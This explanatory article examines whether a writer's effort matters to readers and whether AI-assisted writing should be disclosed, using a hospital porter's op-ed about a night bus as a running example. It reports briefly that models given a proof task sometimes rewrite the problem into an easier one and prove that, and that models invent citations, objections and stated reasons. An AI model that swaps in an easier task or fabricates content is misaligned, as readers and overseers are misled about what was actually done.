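# Writing with AI: whether the writer's effort matters to communication, and whether AI use should be disclosed

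## What writing with AI involves, and the two questions in dispute

Writing with AI means using a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to produce or change text that a person then sends or publishes as their own. It ranges from fixing commas to posting an AI-generated essay that nobody read first. People disagree about whether a text is worth less to its readers when the person behind it put little work into it, and whether writers should say that they used AI. They often argue about both questions at once, and much of the confusion comes from words like "wrote" and "effort", which can each mean several things.

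### From prompt to text

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026) uses the example "The cat sat on the ___", where "mat" has a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions.

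A chatbot uses the same procedure to complete a script. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) describes an imaginary film script in which a person asks an AI assistant for something, but the assistant's reply has been torn off. A machine that predicts the next word can fill in the reply one word at a time. The person's part of the script is the prompt, which can be a single instruction, a page of notes, a transcript of someone talking or a finished draft.

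The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with what its training makes likely. If a writer requests only an article against cutting a bus route, the model will produce the reasons such articles usually give. If the prompt includes a passenger's own account of the route, the model can build on her reasons, though it won't necessarily stick to them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large sample of conversations by topic and found that writing was the most common use at work. Writing accounted for 40% of work messages, and about two thirds of those involved changing text the user supplied, according to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. David Deming, a co-author of the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that typical requests include critiquing an op-ed or "cutting 1,000 words down to 800". These message counts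 run only to mid-2025, and they are a poor guide to finished texts because one request can produce a whole article, while polishing a single paragraph may take ten.

Drafting is more prominent when researchers give people a writing task and observe how they use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 100 participants with access to a model sent it 357 requests, which the paper classes as 38% editing, 30% drafting, 14% asking for opinions or help with the story, and 3% spelling and grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a model to use as they liked. Some asked it for ideas or to review their writing. Others had it expand their text, continue from their first paragraph to the end, or write the whole essay. Twelve refused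 to let it generate the essay at all.

### How common it is

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran AI-text detectors, which estimate how much of a text a model wrote. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the software flagged pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI-generated text. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. It is 32.8% among pages purely in English but around 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

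*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The figure was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release; the overall number is low partly because so much of the web is old. The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% above must come largely from method, since both figures cover old and new pages from the same archive and both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew reports the share of pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and adjusted for pages that the software misses or wrongly flags. For new articles alone, the search-marketing firm Graphite estimates that around half are AI-generated, a share that has been flat since early 2025, as Axios' *AI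 hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports. The share across the whole web can still rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because each year's articles join a stock of older, human-written pages.

By late 2024, roughly 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints appeared to be AI-assisted, according to *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). These complaints are a kind of personal correspondence that leaves a record, whereas nobody can count private letters and emails this way.

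None of these figures separates text that a model generated from text that it revised, which matters for both disputes. Visokay and colleagues, for example, count a page in either case, so a page that someone worked hard on and then had a model revise can be counted the same as a page that nobody read before it was posted.

### One opinion piece, five ways

Suppose that Ruth, a hospital porter, wants her town council to keep the 11.40 night bus, which takes her home after late shifts. She sends a one-page opinion piece to the local news site, under her own name. She could produce it in any of these ways:

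- (A) She writes it herself, without AI.
- (B) She writes it herself and has a model proofread it.
- (C) She talks into her phone on the ride home, and a model tidies the recording into paragraphs.
- (D) She types six bullet points, a model expands them into a page, and she reads the page and edits it.
- (E) She types "write an op-ed against cutting the night bus" and posts the result unread.

Versions B and C are AI-assisted text because the wording comes mainly from Ruth. Versions D and E are AI-generated text because most of the wording comes from the model, even after Ruth's edits to D. The boundary between the two classes is not sharp, and heavier tidying would make C AI-generated. Even the changes in B could alter Ruth's meaning, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that models told to correct only the grammar of student essays still changed what the essays meant.

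An experiment by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, resembles this example. British adults stated their view on a political proposal in three forms: a rating from 0 to 100, a few bullet points and a full paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from just one of the three. The researchers asked the writers to edit that paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers made changes only 23% of the time. The bullet-point condition is close to version D, though Ruth does more editing than most of those writers did. In the rating condition, the model has about as little information as in version E, except that the researchers asked the writers to check the model's paragraph.

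### Effort, ideas, wording and responsibility

Saying that Ruth "wrote" the piece could mean that she worked at it, that the ideas are hers, that the words are hers, or that she is responsible for it. In version A, all four hold, so there is no need to distinguish them. In the other versions, some hold more clearly than others. The times below are only illustrative.

| Version | Effort | Origin of the ideas | Origin of the wording | Responsibility |
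|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An evening | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth, who knows every line |
| B | An evening | Ruth | Ruth, with corrections | Ruth, if she checks the corrections |
| C | A bus ride | Ruth | Mostly Ruth | Ruth, if she reads the tidied text |
| D | Half an hour | Ruth's six points and whatever the model added | Mostly the model | Ruth, who has read and approved it |
| E | Under a minute | The model, apart from the position itself | The model | Ruth in name, though she does not know what it claims |

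Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, had already divided the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles: the animator, who utters the words; the author, who chooses the sentiments and wording; and the principal, whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. A politician reading a speechwriter's text is animator and principal but not author, and few listeners mind. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, point out that the new part is the lack of any cue that someone else may have composed the words. An audience gets that cue from a podium with a presidential seal, but the reader of a colleague's email does not, and assumes the colleague wrote it.

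Goffman's "author" combines ideas with wording, which AI also separates. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that scientific collaboration already did this, since one person may supply the ideas and another the sentences. The paper concludes that someone can be an author without having written the text down, if they produced the aspects of it that are relevant for that kind of text. Ruth therefore has a fair claim to be the author of version D, because an opinion piece rests mainly on its points. Her claim would be much weaker if she had made a poem the same way.

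Neither scheme includes effort, which is the hardest of the four to infer from the method. Imagine that Ruth starts with the prompt from version E but hates the result. She spends four hours rejecting drafts, explaining what the bus is like at midnight and asking for a less pompous opening. She ends up with a page she agrees with, though hardly a phrase is her own. That is more work than version A took, and the case is plausible. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling the style of AI text, cites Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues for the finding that people without AI expertise often struggle to write prompts that work. It also cites Mysore and colleagues, who observed users changing their aims, comparing alternatives and reworking earlier output, as evidence that writing with a model is seldom a single step. Van Nuenen and colleagues likewise argue that much of the labour AI removes from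 a document returns as unseen prompting, checking and repairing.

Ruth could instead write version A on her phone in eight minutes, repeating a rumour about the council's budget and never rereading what she wrote. Every idea and word would be hers, but she would have put in almost no effort.

The news site will hold Ruth responsible for version E just as it would for version A, because her name is on it. But if a councillor calls to ask where the passenger figure in the third paragraph came from, she can answer if she published version A, whereas with version E she may not know the figure is there. A writer becomes responsible for a text just by putting her name on it, but endorsing a text she did not word also requires reading it and accepting it as her own.

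People who use AI at work seem more willing to hide their labour than to hide whose voice a text carries or who can stand behind it. Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 short interviews with professionals and coded whether each person tried to avoid hiding something from colleagues or went along with hiding it. For voice and who could stand behind a text, they counted 344 cases of avoidance and 464 of going along. For labour, meaning effort, attention or uncertainty, they counted 50 and 822. An AI conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and a model did most of the coding, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The gap is still wide enough to survive a fair amount of error, and it counts against the assumption that people at work most want to be honest about effort.

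### What a reader gains

The communicative value of a text is what a reader gets from it, and it has three parts. The first is information about the world, such as how many people ride the 11.40, what the route costs, and what the hospital's late staff would do without it. The second is information about the writer. A reader may gather from Ruth's page that she rides the bus herself, that she is angry, and that she has or hasn't thought about the cost. Van Nuenen and colleagues describe coworkers reading each other's emails this way all day, taking word choice as a sign of attention and noticing mood, urgency and hesitation. The third is a relationship with the writer, which the text can start or sustain. A neighbour who reads the piece can write back to Ruth, disagree with her, or sit next to her at the council meeting.

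Kinds of writing differ in how much they depend on each part. A timetable is nearly all information about the world. In a letter of condolence, both sides usually know the facts already, and the relationship matters most. An opinion piece draws on all three parts, which makes it a useful test case. Version E might give tolerable information about the world, if the model's general points about night buses happen to be true of this one. The reader learns almost nothing about Ruth beyond her position, and if a neighbour writes back to praise the story in the second paragraph, Ruth will not have read it.

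### Two questions, two answers

One question is whether low effort reduces a text's communicative value. Some philosophers take the strong view that AI-generated text is not testimony at all, where testimony is a statement that a person offers as true and can be held to. Economists worry for a different reason. Writing well used to be a costly signal, an act that is easier for people who have the quality it reveals, and a model makes it easy for everyone. Others care only whether the text is true and useful, and see no reason to ask how long it took to write.

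Should writers disclose that they used AI? Some forums, journals and publishers already require it in some form. Even if text that took little effort is worth less, that doesn't settle whether to require disclosure, because AI use is only a loose guide to effort. A rule requiring writers to declare any use of AI covers version B and Ruth's four hours of prompting, but not the eight-minute rant. A defender of labels can fairly reply that AI text takes less work on average, so readers can still learn something about effort from a label. How much they can learn is an empirical question, and it will be less if nearly everyone comes to use a model for something.

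Disclosure labels may also do harm. Van Nuenen and colleagues reject universal disclosure at work, although they believe something is lost when a document no longer reveals the engagement behind it. They cite evidence that writers who disclose AI use can lose trust, and they propose that workplaces specify which kinds of involvement must stay open to inspection, and by whom. For instance, a teacher owes students her attention when she grades their essays, whether or not she owes anyone an explanation of how she worded a memo.

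The inference also fails in the other direction. Someone might think version D is as good as version A and still want Ruth to say how she made it. For example, the news site may have promised its readers the words of local people. Readers who assume she composed each sentence also hold a false belief that she could easily correct, and someone can object to that without thinking the page is less informative.

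## The view that AI-generated text is not testimony

The most sweeping case against AI-generated text does not depend on how long anyone worked on it. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that such text cannot do what readers want writing to do, because there is no mind behind it. LessWrong has since built a policy on this idea. The argument has four steps:

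1. When people share words, they care about the words, and even more about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, AI-generated text has no thinking of that kind behind it.
3. So it cannot play the part in communication that human writing plays.
4. So people should not share it as though someone wrote it, and others would be unwise to read it as though someone had.

On step 1, a neighbour reading Ruth's piece about the night bus may want to know whether the bus matters, but also how a hospital porter weighs its cost and whether Ruth would settle for a minibus. TsviBT would prefer a clumsy or even literally false sentence from a person struggling to express something real to a smooth one from a model, because a reader can often work out what the person meant.

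For step 2, TsviBT describes AI text as flat. There are no working concepts behind the sentences for readers to discover. No inquiry continues after the text ends, so readers will never see a later piece in which the author has found a mistake. Readers also have nobody to question or hold to a norm.

TsviBT advises sending the prompt instead, meaning the short, raw version of the thought. TsviBT argues that senders shouldn't post AI text with surprising claims they haven't investigated, that senders who have investigated the claims could write something better themselves, and that there is no reason to post text that contains nothing surprising. The second point is weak because, as a commenter under the essay objected, making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. Ruth could know the 11.40 better than anyone in town and still write a page that the news site won't print.

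### Two identical texts

An obvious reply to step 1 is that a reader only ever meets the text. If two people think differently but publish the same words, how could the difference matter? TsviBT answers that "text does not screen off thought". One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, learning the second should not change your expectations. Text would screen off thought if

P(claim is true | text, process) = P(claim is true | text)

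for whatever process produced the text.

Suppose versions A and E of Ruth's piece both contain the sentence "Last Tuesday the bus was so full that the driver left two nurses at the stop." Ruth wrote A herself, and she was there. She posted E unread, and the model had added the scene because opinion pieces often have one. A neighbour starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that this happened, and that Ruth would write the sentence half the time if it had and 1% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, reading it from Ruth should raise the neighbour's estimate to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. The model had no information about last Tuesday, so it was equally likely to produce the sentence either way, and reading it from the model should leave the estimate at 10%. The numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give the same kind of gap.

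Another commenter thought that this proves too much, arguing that two texts don't match by luck and that what matters is the process that refined them both. This seems right for long and intricate texts. Producing a correct forty-page proof requires something that functions as an understanding of the mathematics. But the sentence about the nurses contains so little information that a model can easily produce it with no access to the bus stop. How far a text screens off the thought behind it therefore depends on how hard the text would be to produce without knowing the truth.

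TsviBT adds that real texts are rarely identical. Word choice, emphasis and the order of points show how a writer is thinking, and a model supplies these when it writes the text.

### What an assertion commits a speaker to

In TsviBT's account of assertion, a person who gives testimony implies "this is a good thing for me to say right now". Normally that means the speaker believes the statement, came to believe it in a way that tends to produce true beliefs, thinks it relevant, and will explain it if asked. The speaker also stakes some reputation on it.

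Ruth believes what she wrote in version A. She also believes B, which a model proofread, and C, which a model tidied from her dictation, as long as the model didn't change her meaning. In D, where the model expanded her six bullet points, she has read every sentence and could delete anything she thinks false. In E, she holds the overall position but has no opinion of the third paragraph because she has never seen it.

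The grounds test is harder for D to pass. Suppose one of Ruth's bullet points is "always busy", and the model turns it into "the 11.40 carries around sixty passengers a night". Ruth thinks the line sounds right and leaves it in. She now believes it, but only because the model wrote it. To have grounds, she would need to count the passengers or ask the bus company. Human writing can fail in the same way. If Ruth types out a rumour about the council's budget, she has no better grounds for it than for the passenger figure.

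Relevance is less of a problem for D, since Ruth chose what to keep. In E she picked the subject, but nobody judged that any particular paragraph was worth a neighbour's time.

When the questions come, Ruth can answer those about A, B and C, and about her own six points in D. If someone asks about the passenger figure in E, she could paste the question into a chatbot, which would probably write a plausible defence of the number. But that defence would be new text, not a record of why the number is there.

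Ruth does, however, stake her reputation in all five versions by putting her name on the piece. TsviBT insists that a writer who turns out to be wrong can't excuse the error by saying that the post was only AI text. So version E does carry a commitment, because Ruth puts her reputation behind claims that she has never considered and may not be able to defend.

TsviBT also cares about what happens when many people rely on each other's word. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls Alice a cheat, anyone judging Alice should want to know whether both heard it from Eve. AI text makes such shared sources hard to trace. Five residents who each post a version E would look like five witnesses to the state of the night bus, even though all five pieces came from a model with no experience of it.

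### Speaker's meaning

The distinction between telling people something and merely causing them to believe it long predates chatbots. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, begins with two senses of "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. In the second case, a person meant something by the rings, or at least should have.

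For Grice, to mean something in this second sense is to intend to produce a belief partly through the audience's recognition of that very intention. He reaches this definition by rejecting simpler ones. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but isn't telling the detective anything, because the trick works only if the detective doesn't see the intention. Making the intention open isn't enough either. If I show Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X, Mr. X will draw the same conclusion as if he had found the photograph by accident. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, it will persuade him only if he takes me to be informing him, and not just doodling.

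A neighbour who believes the passenger figure in version E is like a man looking at a drawing. She believes it because she thinks Ruth is informing her, but Ruth had no such intention. She can't treat the page as evidence, as she could a photograph, because nothing connects the figure to the actual bus.

Grice did not think that speakers must consciously plan everything they mean. We presume that people intend what their words normally convey unless we have a good reason to think otherwise. On this view, Ruth can mean a sentence in version D when she posts it, even if she didn't compose it. The presumption also explains why version E misleads her neighbours, who apply it to paragraphs she never saw.

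Moran (2005) argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that believing a speaker is different from believing a statement. When a speaker tells you something, they openly take responsibility for its truth. On his view, this makes the utterance a reason for you to believe it, and a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

Whether version E contains assertions by Ruth depends on which theory of assertion one accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) describes two broad families. One defines assertion by the speaker's intentions towards the hearer's mind, so Ruth asserts that the bus should stay and very little else. The other defines it by a change in the social relation between speaker and addressee, so Ruth may well have asserted the whole page, since the town can now hold her to it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Assertion* summarise a further standard,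 from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, that speakers must know the content of an assertion to be true if it is to serve as proper testimony. Version E fails that standard, but the standard applies only to testimony, so Ruth can have broken it only if she testified.

This is a difficulty for TsviBT's title. TsviBT treats AI text as outside assertion altogether, but also insists that people who post it can't disown it. The second claim fits better with calling version E bad testimony than with saying it isn't testimony. Readers lose about as much either way, since bad testimony about the nurses is no more useful to them than a sentence nobody asserted.

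### Whether a machine can testify

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) collects the usual reasons for denying that an AI model can itself testify. A testifier must intend to convey something, and most theorists assume that machines have no intentions. We must also be able to assess a testifier as rational and responsible, but when a computer gives a false answer, as the philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out, we blame the programmer or the way we used it. Finally, testimony involves trust, which a speaker can betray, whereas a machine can only disappoint the people who rely on it.

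Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" for this sort of reason. But she doesn't think that a traveller who learns that a machine produced the announcement loses her basis for believing it. Text that isn't testimony can still be a good source of information, such as train times.

Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*. They look at how assertion develops in children and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an early form of assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) holds that present models can't assert in the strict sense, because assertion is a cooperative way of passing on knowledge. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) rejects the usual view. It argues that users adjust their trust in a model by subject, difficulty and track record, as people do with informants, so they can't dismiss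 its output as mere data whenever it suits them.

The disagreement extends to whether the output means anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the view in its title. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) replies that chatbot sentences express propositions and can be true or false, even though there are good reasons to doubt that chatbots have a speaker's intentions. The reply is much more plausible, since a reader can find an error in a train timetable without asking whether anyone meant it.

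Freiman proposes a separate category called "AI-testimony". The output must have propositional content, it must reach the hearer with no other human directly involved, and the hearer must experience it as similar to human speech. A chatbot's answer to a question about night buses would qualify. Version E would not, because Ruth delivers it, and it is also a poor example of human testimony.

### Not anyone's testimony, or not yours

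TsviBT's essay conflates two claims. The stronger one is that AI text is nobody's testimony, because there is no mind behind it. The weaker one, which a commenter offered as a friendly amendment, is that AI text is not *your* testimony, whatever else it may be.

The strong claim is much harder to defend. Some commenters argued that a model always writes as a simulated someone. Others objected to the statement that no mind is "carrying out investigations", since a model given a hard scientific problem will test and correct its own work. TsviBT replied that the relevant investigations are those that end in interesting new concepts. That claim is narrower than the essay's, and it has since become less plausible. *mathematics is not rational really* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tom Hales and Timothy Gowers both regard an AI as the legitimate author of the counterexample to Erdős's unit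 distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. One can still deny that the system had a mind, but a lack of investigation is no longer a good reason to do so.

The weaker claim doesn't depend on any of this. Suppose Ruth asks her cousin Dan, who certainly has a mind, for an article against cutting the night bus, and posts it under her own name without reading it. Even if Dan believes every word, Ruth doesn't know what the third paragraph contains, can't answer questions about it and didn't see the two nurses. The neighbour who thinks she is hearing from Ruth is no better off than if a model had written the article, and a conscious, sincere and brilliant model wouldn't help her either. The LessWrong moderator who selected the essay for wider attention took a similar view. He or she doubted the broader claims about missing "mental elements"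 but thought most of the reasons would still hold for better models.

The two claims support different advice. If AI text has nothing behind it, there is little point in reading it, however it is labelled. If it simply isn't Ruth's testimony, the fault is in presenting it as hers, which she could correct with an honest caption. "I asked a chatbot for the case for the 11.40 and haven't read the answer" is true testimony, though it might put readers off. If she had checked the answer closely and found it accurate, saying so would tell readers much more.

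### Text that readers can check

The main objection to TsviBT is that people often read to learn about the world and don't much care about the writer. One commenter held that for most kinds of communication, what counts is how well the text matches the facts. For example, a model might write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Once the checker accepts the proof, people can be confident in the theorem regardless of whose thinking produced it. If a model then puts the proof into prose, and readers have reason to trust the translation, the prose is worth reading too.

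Another commenter used two example posts to show that the effect of AI authorship on a text's value depends on the kind of text. One post is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If both turn out to be AI output, the number keeps its value but the collection becomes worthless, whether or not readers could have detected the AI.

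A good reply from TsviBT is that most of what people tell each other is hard to check. The essay's examples include expert opinions, obscure observations, personal stories and reports about one's own mind. In the comments, the reply to the objection was largely agreement, followed by a list of cases the objection leaves out, such as people who stake their reputation on having weighed evidence others can't easily weigh.

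Even when a proof checker accepts a proof, someone still has to vouch that it proves the intended statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model sometimes rewrites a problem into an easier one and proves that instead. The checker confirms only the proof of the statement it received. But any competent reader can compare that statement with the intended one, so this is a reason for care and hardly a reason to want a human author.

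The argument is therefore strongest where the writer is part of the subject. Only someone who was at the stop, or who spoke to someone who was, can tell Ruth's neighbours about the two nurses, and only Ruth can tell them what she thinks. The argument is weakest for claims that readers can check themselves, such as the printed departure times. The passenger figure falls in between, because a neighbour could ask the bus company but in practice will take somebody's word for it. If a model had a good record on similar questions, she could reasonably rely on it, much as she relies on a station announcement. But she would need to know that she was relying on a model, and Ruth's byline would lead her to think she was relying on Ruth. The commenter who raised the objection also wanted to know which text was AI-generated, even where its origin made little difference to its value.

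### Willison's rule

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, has a working rule close to this boundary. If text on the blog expresses opinions or uses "I", Willison wrote it. Willison lets a model proofread the blog, update code documentation, or write a project's README, the page that introduces the software to new users.

Willison edits stray opinions out of the README, and a search for first-person pronouns wouldn't find them all. A model might write "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain." The sentence looks like a plain description, but it gives the designer's reasons, which the model has made up.

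The same care applies when AI-generated text represents someone else's views. In May 2026, Willison reproduced an editors' note in which the New York Times admitted that a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, was an AI-generated summary of his views that the software had rendered as a quotation. Such a summary can be useful if it is accurate, but it shouldn't be presented as a quotation unless he said those words.

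AI-generated documentation can also cause problems. In July 2026 the software engineer Kenton Varda, whom Willison also quoted, barred a team from using AI to describe its code changes. The descriptions listed details that a reviewer could see in the code and left out the broader framing needed to understand it. Reviewers could check everything in the descriptions, but they still didn't get a colleague's judgement about what was worth pointing out.

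Under Willison's rule, Ruth could publish version A or B, and she could have a model draft a factual box about the route to go beside either one. C is a borderline case, since the words are mostly hers but the model arranged them. She could not publish D, because an opinion piece is almost entirely opinion, and the rule makes no exception for a writer who has read the model's sentences and agrees with them. TsviBT is more lenient and grants that the objection weakens the more a writer changes the text.

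## The view that writing without effort wastes the reader's time

Many people who dislike AI-generated text think the sender should have done more work, and have no opinion about whether a machine can testify. Three arguments support their complaint: skipping the work makes the ideas worse, it is unfair to the reader, and the reader learns no more from the finished page than from the prompt. One of these objections can apply to a text when another doesn't. For example, a porter who has thought about the night bus for years may have excellent ideas but still treat her readers badly by posting a page she hasn't checked.

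### Writing as a way of thinking

People who write about something they don't understand produce a mess until they sort out the idea. Mills (2026), in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, therefore takes clear prose as a sign of a worked-out thought. It is no longer a sign when a model does the writing, because a model will write clearly about an idea that is vague or stupid. It will also find citations on request, good or not, and if asked to criticize a muddled argument, it will make up objections for the writer to hedge against. The resulting page has sources and caveats but no considered thought.

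Mills claims that writing improves the writer's ideas, and that readers can tell from clear prose that this has happened. The Rust project, which maintains a programming language, has a similar worry about the second claim. The first problem listed in Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) is that polished work no longer indicates effort and understanding. How much readers have lost depends on how reliably polish indicated these before, which labour-market data can help show.

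In *Writes and Write-Nots*, Graham (2024) argues that there is a kind of thinking people can do only by writing. Graham predicts that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write, because AI has removed nearly all the pressure to learn. Graham compares this to physical strength, which most jobs used to build but which people now get by choosing to exercise. If Graham is right, relying on AI to write harms writers first and readers later, when the ideas get worse.

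Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, says she often gets stuck on a transition while turning an outline into prose, then realises that it won't work because the two points shouldn't be next to each other. A model given the same outline, she says, won't check whether the outline is bad. *why you should almost never use ai to write anything*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes these remarks from a podcast.

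Suppose two of Ruth's six bullet points in version D are "always full" and "a minibus would be cheaper". If she writes the page herself, she has to connect them, and she will notice that a minibus can't hold everyone on a full bus. She might drop a point, or work out that the bus is only full on Fridays, which would make a better article. A model may write "At the same time, a smaller vehicle could reduce costs", which is smooth enough that she could easily approve it.

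If the forum essay is right, catching such problems by reading carefully would be much harder for Ruth than it sounds. Its author, who knows a lot about AI chip smuggling, asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph on the subject and checked it phrase by phrase. Claude gave the chips' small size as one reason they are easy to smuggle. But smugglers usually move whole servers, which are not small, and they mostly relabel them, so they don't need to hide them. The author thinks a reader without this background would have missed most of the faults, whereas anyone writing the paragraph would have run into their own confusion. The test is somewhat unfair to Claude, since the prompt was a single sentence and included none of the author's knowledge. The essay says the same faults appear when a writer supplies detailed notes, but it gives no example.

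Mills offers a fairer test, though it is a single case. While revising the abstract of an academic paper, Mills gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments and got back an abstract that looked good. Mills then wrote a new one from scratch, and only while doing so noticed that Claude had included things the abstract didn't need and stressed things that weren't important. This is a demanding test of the view that writing is thinking, because an abstract only summarises thinking already done, and Mills still learned something by rewriting it.

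These witnesses all write or edit a great deal, and people who think best on paper will naturally report that thinking happens on paper. Other people think by arguing. Ruth may have spent months making her case in the hospital canteen, and someone there may have raised the minibus long ago. Writing also doesn't guarantee that a person will find the gaps in an argument. Conspiracy theorists have written very long books by hand without finding theirs. A writer who asks a model whether her outline holds together may well learn that it doesn't, so Collier's point applies mainly to people who don't ask. Many won't, since people who use a model to save time are unlikely to look for reasons to start again.

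Mills, an editor, argues that writers who did their thinking elsewhere can write the text themselves once their thinking is clear. lukstafi replies in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* that for someone with a full-time job, the alternative to using an LLM is often not writing the text at all.

The argument therefore gives readers a reason to expect worse ideas, on average, from people who skip the writing, but readers can't use it to tell whether the ideas on a particular page are bad.

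### What the writer owes the reader

Until recently, a page took longer to write than to read. Martsinovich, in *It's rude to show AI output to people*, says that text therefore came with a "proof-of-thought", since a human had at least spent some time on it. Martsinovich compares today's readers to the aliens in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, who pick up human chatter, find that it uses up their attention and gives them nothing, and conclude that it must be an attack.

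Oxide, a computer company, makes a similar point in its guidance to staff on using language models. Readers assume that the writer put more effort into the text than they will need to read it. This gives them a reason to work through a difficult paragraph, because the writer presumably understood it. If a model wrote the paragraph, perhaps nobody understood it, and a reader could spend an hour looking for a coherent idea that isn't there.

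Even before AI, writers didn't have to spend more time on a page than all its readers combined. If 300 people read a page for two minutes each, they spend ten hours on it, whether the writer spent an evening or a minute. But having to spend an evening on a page discourages the writer from publishing things she considers hardly worth saying. If a page takes one minute, she might publish separate pages about the night bus, the bins and the hospital car park, even if she has little to say about any of them.

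A writer's effort is most useful when many people will read the result. If Ruth spends half an hour cutting her page so that it takes one minute to read, she saves the town five hours. Spending the same half hour on a note to one colleague would take more time than it saved.

In *If You are Asking for Human Attention, Demonstrate Human Effort*, Bedor describes a case from software engineering in which a teammate had an AI critique a design Bedor had proposed. The teammate passed on the critique with a warning that it might contain mistakes because "I didn't read this". Bedor wondered why a document that wasn't worth the teammate's time should be worth anyone else's.

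The teammate had been completely honest, but this didn't help, because Bedor learned only that nobody had yet judged the critique worth reading. Some of its points may have been good, but Bedor could have prompted an AI too. A colleague could have added an opinion about which points mattered. Bedor still sends teammates AI-generated material when it is useful, with a clear label and some commentary, and reviews AI-generated code before asking anyone else to look at it.

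A stricter view is that it is wrong in itself for a writer to skip the effort. Larsson writes in *The social contract of writing* that it is infuriating to read something and then realise that the author didn't put in the corresponding time, even if the content is correct and properly researched. On this view, a writer who reduces the effort breaks a contract with the reader.

Writing while watching movies on television complicates this view, because it takes time but not full attention. If a writer owes readers time, those hours count in full. If she owes them attention, an hour of careful prompting might count for more than a distracted day of writing.

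Readers probably aren't owed effort in most cases. A colleague who texts "the 11.40 is cancelled tonight" helps everyone who planned to catch it, even though the message took five seconds to write. A councillor who works for a month on a report based on the wrong year's figures wastes her readers' time as well as her own. People mostly want the result, and they care about effort because it tends to go with good results. Nearly everyone would choose a good result that took little effort over a bad one that took a lot.

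Letters of condolence, apologies and thank-you notes are exceptions, because the writer's effort is part of what they are giving. Oxide's rules make roughly this distinction. Staff must never use a model to write chat messages, emails or review comments, where the recipient clearly expects to hear from a person. They may use one for what the company calls operational writing, such as technical documentation or a detailed response to a customer's request for proposals, because "the reader's expectation is correctness, not authorship". A person must still verify the text and take responsibility for it.

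Even readers who care only about results can fairly object when a sender passes on an AI-generated page unread. Somebody has to check the page before anyone relies on it, and the sender has left that job to the recipient, who often knows less about what the page was supposed to do. If it goes to 300 people, either all of them check the same claims or, more likely, nobody does.

To avoid this, Martsinovich proposes a rule that people should pass on AI output only if they have adopted it as their own or the recipient has agreed to receive it. Under this rule, people can offer a colleague the log of a useful chat, because the colleague can say no, but they shouldn't ask for a review of code that an AI wrote in 15 minutes before reviewing it themselves.

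The recipient also needs some way to know that the sender has adopted the text. Willison (2026), in *Don't be a meat proxy*, passes on advice from Niklas Gruhn, who uses "meat proxy" for a person who pastes AI output to colleagues without thinking. Gruhn tells people to read the output, understand it, validate it, and then reply in their own words, which is "a decent certificate" that they have done the rest. The certificate is imperfect because a model can also rewrite its answer in a casual style. But for a sender who follows the advice honestly, restating the answer is a small piece of writing, so it may also expose a gap, as Collier describes.

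### "I'd rather read the prompt"

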